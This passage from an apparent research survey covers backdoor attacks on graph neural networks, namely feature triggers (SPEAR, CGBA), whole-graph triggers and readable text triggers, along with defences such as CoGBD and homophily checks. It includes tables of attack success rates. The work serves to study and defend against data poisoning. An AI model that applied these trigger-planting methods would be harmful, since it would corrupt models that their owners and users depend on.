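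PRAETORIAN sometimes missed most of the trigger nodes when the attacker attached very small triggers to victims that already belonged to the target class. Such a trigger has little internal pattern, and hiding it barely changes a prediction that was already correct. In the hardest of these cases, PRAETORIAN found only about a quarter of the trigger nodes and left an ASR of 18.1%. But even without a defence, this attack was much weaker, with an ASR of 53.7%. When the attacker strengthened it by using more victims or larger triggers, PRAETORIAN found more of the trigger nodes.

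Large, noisy triggers were a more serious weakness of the defence. Random noise makes the trigger nodes harder to predict from one another, and using many nodes spreads the influence so that no single node stands out. Some of these attacks kept an ASR of 80% or more on Cora after the defence, sometimes with little loss of clean accuracy. The attacker had to add many nodes, though, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a simple check for victims with an unusual number of links might find these attacks.

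## Graph triggers that add no nodes

Blended images and injected nodes differ in the type of data and in whether the trigger is inside the classified item or beside it. Feature-based triggers help separate the effects of these two differences. The data are still a graph, but the attacker writes the trigger into the features of an existing node, so the node contains both the trigger and genuine content, like an image with a patch added.

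### SPEAR: a few altered features

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR*, present an attack that leaves every link in the graph as it was. The attacker may change 2% of a node's features, or five features if that is more. This allows about 29 of the 1,433 features on Cora, 10 of the 500 on PubMed and 5 of the 128 on OGB-arxiv. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker trains a graph network on the clean graph and picks the nodes it is least sure about in each predicted class, fewer than 1% of the training nodes in all. Such nodes carry little evidence for their true class that could compete with the trigger.
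2. The attacker finds the features that contribute most to the network's predictions over all labelled nodes, and leaves out any that would be risky to alter, such as a credit record.
3. A generator takes in the combined features of the victim's neighbourhood and computes a change t for the chosen features. The victim's new features are x′ = x + t, where t is zero everywhere else.
4. The attacker gives the training victims the target label.

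As with a stamped patch, most of the item stays untouched, but t differs from victim to victim, so SPEAR is closer to the sample-specific image attacks. When Ding and colleagues replaced the neighbourhood information in step 3 with the victim's features alone, ASR fell by 22 percentage points on Cora but only about one on OGB-arxiv.

The generator's training also includes a term meant to keep x′ similar to x by cosine similarity. This limits the size of the trigger better than it did in UGBA, because the attacker can't scale up the unchanged features. If x is (1, 0), adding 1 to the second feature lowers the similarity to 0.71, and adding 10 lowers it to 0.10. (As printed, the formula has a minus sign that would reward dissimilarity instead, which may be a misprint.)

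SPEAR's ASR stayed above 89% on PubMed and OGB-arxiv with only 0.05% of the training nodes poisoned, and the attack still worked well when the attacker could change just one of OGB-arxiv's 128 features. The harder requirement is access to existing nodes, so SPEAR suits an attacker who already controls some of them.

### CGBA: a fixed trigger and true labels

Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present an attack that more closely resembles the stamped patch, called CGBA, in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*. The attacker always overwrites the same 5% of the features with the same values. Only nodes that already belong to the target class are poisoned, so every label stays correct.

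Because the poisoned nodes keep their correct labels, their other features also point to the target class, and the network is less likely to learn to rely on the trigger. The attacker therefore picks target-class nodes that a surrogate model classifies with low confidence. As in UGBA, the selection also penalizes links, which favors poorly connected nodes. Against a graph convolutional network, CGBA had an ASR of 98.9% on Cora after poisoning 2% of the training nodes and 96.7% on PubMed after poisoning 1%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

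Xia and colleagues also tested pruning and a stricter version that isolates the nodes at the ends of suspicious links. The ASR stayed between 95.55% and 98.89%. They did not test an outlier filter.

### Defences that cut links

Pan and Chen tested SPEAR on four graphs. The table shows its ASR under each defence, including CoGBD, their own:

| Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
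| None | 97.27% | 92.84% | 100% | 96.56% |
| Pruning | 99.56% | 95.38% | 95.89% | 98.91% |
| Outlier filter | 99.41% | 90.01% | 90.39% | 72.55% |
| RIGBD | 62.28% | 89.95% | 99.99% | 96.61% |
| CoGBD | 0.00% | 7.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the same experiments, the outlier filter stopped GTA and UGBA almost completely on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, but it doesn't protect the owner when the trigger adds no nodes. The figures don't show that the filter is unable to detect a trigger inside an existing node.

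The filter in these tests only cuts the links of the nodes that DOMINANT flags. This disconnects an injected trigger from its victim. With SPEAR, the abnormal node is the victim itself, and cutting its links leaves the trigger in its features. This can even help the attacker, because a graph convolution then gives those features more weight. For a victim with four neighbours, the weight rises from 1/5 to 1 if the defender cuts all four links. Pruning has the same flaw, and SPEAR's ASR rose slightly after pruning on three of the four graphs.

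DOMINANT may therefore have flagged many SPEAR victims without lowering the ASR. Deleting the flagged nodes, as the original experiment with this filter did, would have been a fairer test. Ding and colleagues obtained similar results, with an ASR of 88.9% to 96.3% after outlier filtering on three graphs, but they also describe the filter as removing links.

RIGBD fails for a different reason, because it relies on a victim's prediction changing sharply when RIGBD drops the link to a trigger, and SPEAR has no such link. Suppose a victim's own features score +6 for the target label, each of its four clean neighbours scores −1, and the network averages them. The average is (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. If RIGBD drops two of the links, the average rises to (6 − 2)/3 ≈ 1.33, which is further towards the target label, so the predicted class doesn't change.

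RIGBD's version of the test is even less sensitive to SPEAR's trigger, because it leaves out each node's own features, the only place where SPEAR hides the trigger. In the example, only the neighbours' average remains, and it is −1 whether the node has four links or two. Pan and Chen dropped the links around each node one at a time and found that the predictions for SPEAR's victims varied no more than those for clean nodes. This doesn't explain why the ASR on Cora was 62.28%, lower than the 91.56% that Ding and colleagues measured.

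Anti-backdoor learning, a defence borrowed from images, did little better on most graphs. It isolates the training examples that a network learns fastest, because backdoors are often easier to learn than real classes. It reduced SPEAR's ASR to 20% on Flickr but left it above 93% on the other three graphs.

### Comparing a node with its neighbours

An attacker who changes only node features leaves the graph's links intact, so a defender can still use them to tell which nodes should resemble one another. Pictures have no such links, so a defender looking for pictures similar to a suspect one has to choose them by their pixels, which include the trigger.

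Feature homophily measures how well a node fits in with its neighbours. It is the cosine similarity between the node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. For example, if the neighbours' average is (1, 0.5, 1, 0) and the node's features are (1, 0, 1, 0), its homophily is 0.94. If an attacker changes only the last feature, raising it to 3, the homophily falls to 0.40.

Pan and Chen measured the averages for SPEAR and for three node-injection attacks:

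| Nodes | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean nodes (SPEAR graphs) | 0.1763 | 0.2642 | 0.3201 | 0.8143 |
| SPEAR victims | 0.1208 | 0.0887 | 0.3098 | 0.0852 |
| GTA victims | 0.1332 | 0.1439 | 0.2273 | 0.5847 |
| UGBA victims | 0.1253 | 0.1936 | 0.2646 | 0.7095 |
| DPGBA victims | 0.1422 | 0.1777 | 0.2716 | 0.5251 |
| DPGBA trigger nodes | 0.0691 | 0.0039 | −0.1033 | 0.0914 |

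On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR's victims have a homophily of 0.09, compared with 0.81 for clean nodes, so the trigger is probably easy to notice. If the change t is at right angles to both the victim's own features and its neighbours', it would have to be about nine times as long as the original feature vector to lower homophily that much. A change that points away from the neighbours' features could be smaller. In either case, the five altered features, out of 128, can dominate the node's feature vector.

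Flickr is the exception, because the victims' average there is only 3% below that of clean nodes. By the same estimate, the trigger would be about a quarter as long as the original features. A defender could not reliably separate the two groups by such a small difference.

Some of the gap may also have existed before the attack, because SPEAR picks nodes that are hard for a network to classify, and nodes that differ from their neighbours are often hard to classify. The table compares victims with all clean nodes, not with the same nodes before the attacker changed them.

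DPGBA's trigger nodes are just as far from their neighbours on OGB-arxiv, with an average of 0.0914, even though the attacker trains them to look like clean nodes. This training makes a node's features plausible for the graph as a whole, but doesn't require them to fit the place where the attacker attaches the node. A medical paper, for example, is ordinary in a large citation network but out of place if all its links lead to computer graphics papers.

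### How CoGBD finds SPEAR

CoGBD (Consistency-guided Graph Backdoor Defense) doesn't use homophily directly. It trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph to rebuild both a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. Each node i then gets the score

e_i = ‖x_i − x̄_i‖² + α‖m_i − m̄_i‖² + β‖x_i − m̄_i‖²

x_i holds the node's features and m_i the combined features of its neighbours, and x̄_i and m̄_i are the rebuilt versions. The last term measures the distance between the node and its rebuilt neighbourhood, so unlike cosine similarity it also responds to large features that point in the right direction.

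Suppose the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct the last feature as near zero, its usual value. For the altered node (1, 0, 1, 3), it reconstructs the features as (1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3) and the neighbourhood as (0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.3). With α and β at 1, the three terms are 7.34, 0.11 and 7.56, for a total score of 15.01. A clean node (1, 0, 1, 0) that the autoencoder reconstructs about as well as its neighbours would score well below 1.

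CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the highest scores. If a flagged node has no label, it might be a trigger node, so the defender removes its links. If it has a label, it might be a victim, so the final training lowers the network's confidence in that label. The second response is the one that matters against SPEAR, because it acts on the victim itself.

With CoGBD, SPEAR's ASR was between 0% and 7.27%, and clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an undefended network's. CoGBD found all of SPEAR's victims on all four graphs in the main tests, including Flickr. Homophily hardly differed on Flickr, so the autoencoder must have detected something else there, perhaps unusual values in the features that SPEAR selected.

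Most of the flagged nodes are clean. The training part of OGB-arxiv has about 135,000 nodes, so a 3% cut flags about 4,060, of which at most 565 are victims. A 1% cut flagged only about 1,350 nodes and still included every victim, so CoGBD ranks victims higher than the 3% cut suggests. In another test, Pan and Chen raised the number of victims to 1,017, and CoGBD found 76.6% of them. The cut was large enough to include them all, so CoGBD may have missed some because the autoencoder had begun to learn the trigger as a normal pattern.

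The evidence is mixed on whether CoGBD succeeds because it compares nodes with their neighbours. On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR's ASR stayed at or below 0.72% when Pan and Chen removed any one of CoGBD's three terms. They didn't test the node's own reconstruction error alone, which is the part most like DOMINANT's feature score, so a plain outlier detector might have found these victims too. The comparison mattered more against DPGBA, whose ASR rose to 79% without the last term.

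CoGBD also found a smaller share of DPGBA's trigger nodes as the triggers grew. On OGB-arxiv, it found all of them when each trigger had one node, 69.6% with three nodes and 18.2% with five. In a larger trigger, a trigger node's neighbours are mostly other trigger nodes, which probably makes it look consistent with its surroundings. Detection of the victims rose from 62.0% to 93.8% as the triggers grew, and the ASR stayed near zero throughout.

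### Does an effective attack have to lower homophily?

Pan and Chen present a theorem, based on strong assumptions, that the victims of any effective graph backdoor attack have lower average feature homophily than clean nodes. If it held in general, no attacker could escape checks based on feature homophily.

The proof uses a graph network without nonlinear steps and measures similarity by the inner product x · m, where m is the average of the neighbours' features. For a feature-based attack, it divides the change to the victim into λg, which pushes the victim towards the target class, and a remainder r. The new homophily is

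x · m + λ(g · m) + r · m

The proof then assumes that g · m is negative on average, meaning the neighbours point away from the target class, and that r · m is not positive. Under these assumptions the homophily must fall. For example, if x · m is 2, λ(g · m) is −0.6 and r · m is 0, it falls to 1.4.

The assumption about r is the easiest to challenge. Pan and Chen argue that an attacker who cares about success has no reason to make the remainder resemble the neighbours, but this holds only if the attacker doesn't expect the check. An attacker who expects it could choose r so that r · m is 0.8, which would raise the homophily to 2.2, above its original value. CGBA's training already penalises victims that differ from their neighbours.

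CGBA also casts doubt on the assumption about g. Its training victims belong to the target class, and in a citation network most of their neighbours probably do too, so pushing a victim towards the target class may make it more like its neighbours. Xia and colleagues found that a stricter similarity requirement raised the ASR on PubMed as long as they gave it a low weight, so the attacker may get some of this disguise without lowering the ASR. At test time the victims come from other classes and the mismatch should return, but the network has already learned the backdoor. Pan and Chen mention CGBA but didn't test CoGBD against it.

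Two other assumptions are close to what the proof is meant to show. The first is that clean nodes have at least the average homophily of the whole graph. If that average covers only the clean nodes and the victims, this amounts to assuming that clean nodes score at least as high as victims. The second is that node-injection attacks lower homophily by some margin. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem, and they cover four attacks that weren't designed to pass this test.

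They also cover only graphs whose linked nodes are somewhat similar. In a marketplace, buyers mostly link to sellers, so a clean buyer may look nothing like its neighbours. An autoencoder could learn which kinds of seller a buyer tends to have, so the first two terms of CoGBD's score might remain useful. But the last term would penalise every ordinary buyer, and a victim whose features moved towards those of its neighbours would score better than a clean node.

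### When the item is a whole graph

Whether a trigger is added alongside the classified items or alters one of them also depends on the task. Some models classify entire graphs, such as molecules, so each training item is a separate graph. Adding trigger nodes to one of these graphs alters the item itself, much as adding a patch alters a picture.

BadImplant, the attack by Khan and colleagues, adds a random group of nodes to a graph and joins it to the graph with one link. By default, the group has a fifth as many nodes as an average graph. Three different triggers lead to three target labels. Two of the datasets are MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures converted into graphs, in which each node is a patch of similar pixels and links join related patches. These graphs average 75 nodes for MNIST and 118 for CIFAR-10.

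All three had an ASR above 99.8% on both datasets, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, a trigger of about two nodes was enough for an ASR of at least 99%. If a filter gives each graph a single score, a trigger this small contributes little to that score, just as a small patch contributes little to an image's distance from the mean.

A defender can still look inside the graph. The default trigger is a densely linked group of nodes with a single link to the rest of the graph. That should be easy to search for in a graph made from an image, where nodes have many links. Khan and colleagues tested two defences, randomized smoothing and fine-pruning, but neither is an outlier filter, so their results don't show how well such a search would work.

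False labels can also make a poisoned graph easier to detect, because its structure doesn't fit the class it is labeled as. *Stealthy Yet Effective* (2025) reports that when existing attacks kept the true labels, their poisoned graphs looked less anomalous, but their attack success rates fell considerably.

### Triggers that people can read

In many real graphs, a node's features come from text, such as an abstract or a user's profile. An attacker can put the trigger in this text without changing the links, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) do in *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs*. Their generator computes features for each victim node, and a decoder turns these into words. The attacker then either replaces the node's text with these words or adds them to the end of it.

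Under pruning and outlier filtering, replacement kept an ASR of at least 99.7% on Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv, and addition kept between 81.6% and 99.4%. But people can read these triggers, unlike a list of 500 word weights. Any reader would notice one replacement text for a Cora paper, which consists almost entirely of the phrase "dozens of arguments for the elimination of algorithms" repeated six times.

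Luo and colleagues measure naturalness mainly by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts each next word badly. Repetition makes the next word easy to predict, so perplexity can fail to detect repetitive text. They suggest that defenders compare a node's text with its neighbours' text, which is another form of the homophily check.

Better-written text removes the obvious signs of a trigger. In *Trojaning the Alignment*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) attack models that match graphs with language. Their attacker does add nodes, and has a language model write five fluent descriptions in the style of the target class, keeping keywords from the victim's own text. The attacker then uses the description whose features are closest to the generator's target features. On Cora and OGB-arxiv, the average attack success rate (ASR) was at least 95.2% against pruning, an outlier filter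 and DOMINANT.

This attacker has unusual power, including control of the model that converts text into features, and poisons far more of the data than the roughly 1% in SPEAR. The method also gives every node in a trigger the same description, and the default trigger has eight nodes. A simple search for duplicate text among a victim's new neighbours should therefore find the trigger, even if the text sounds natural.
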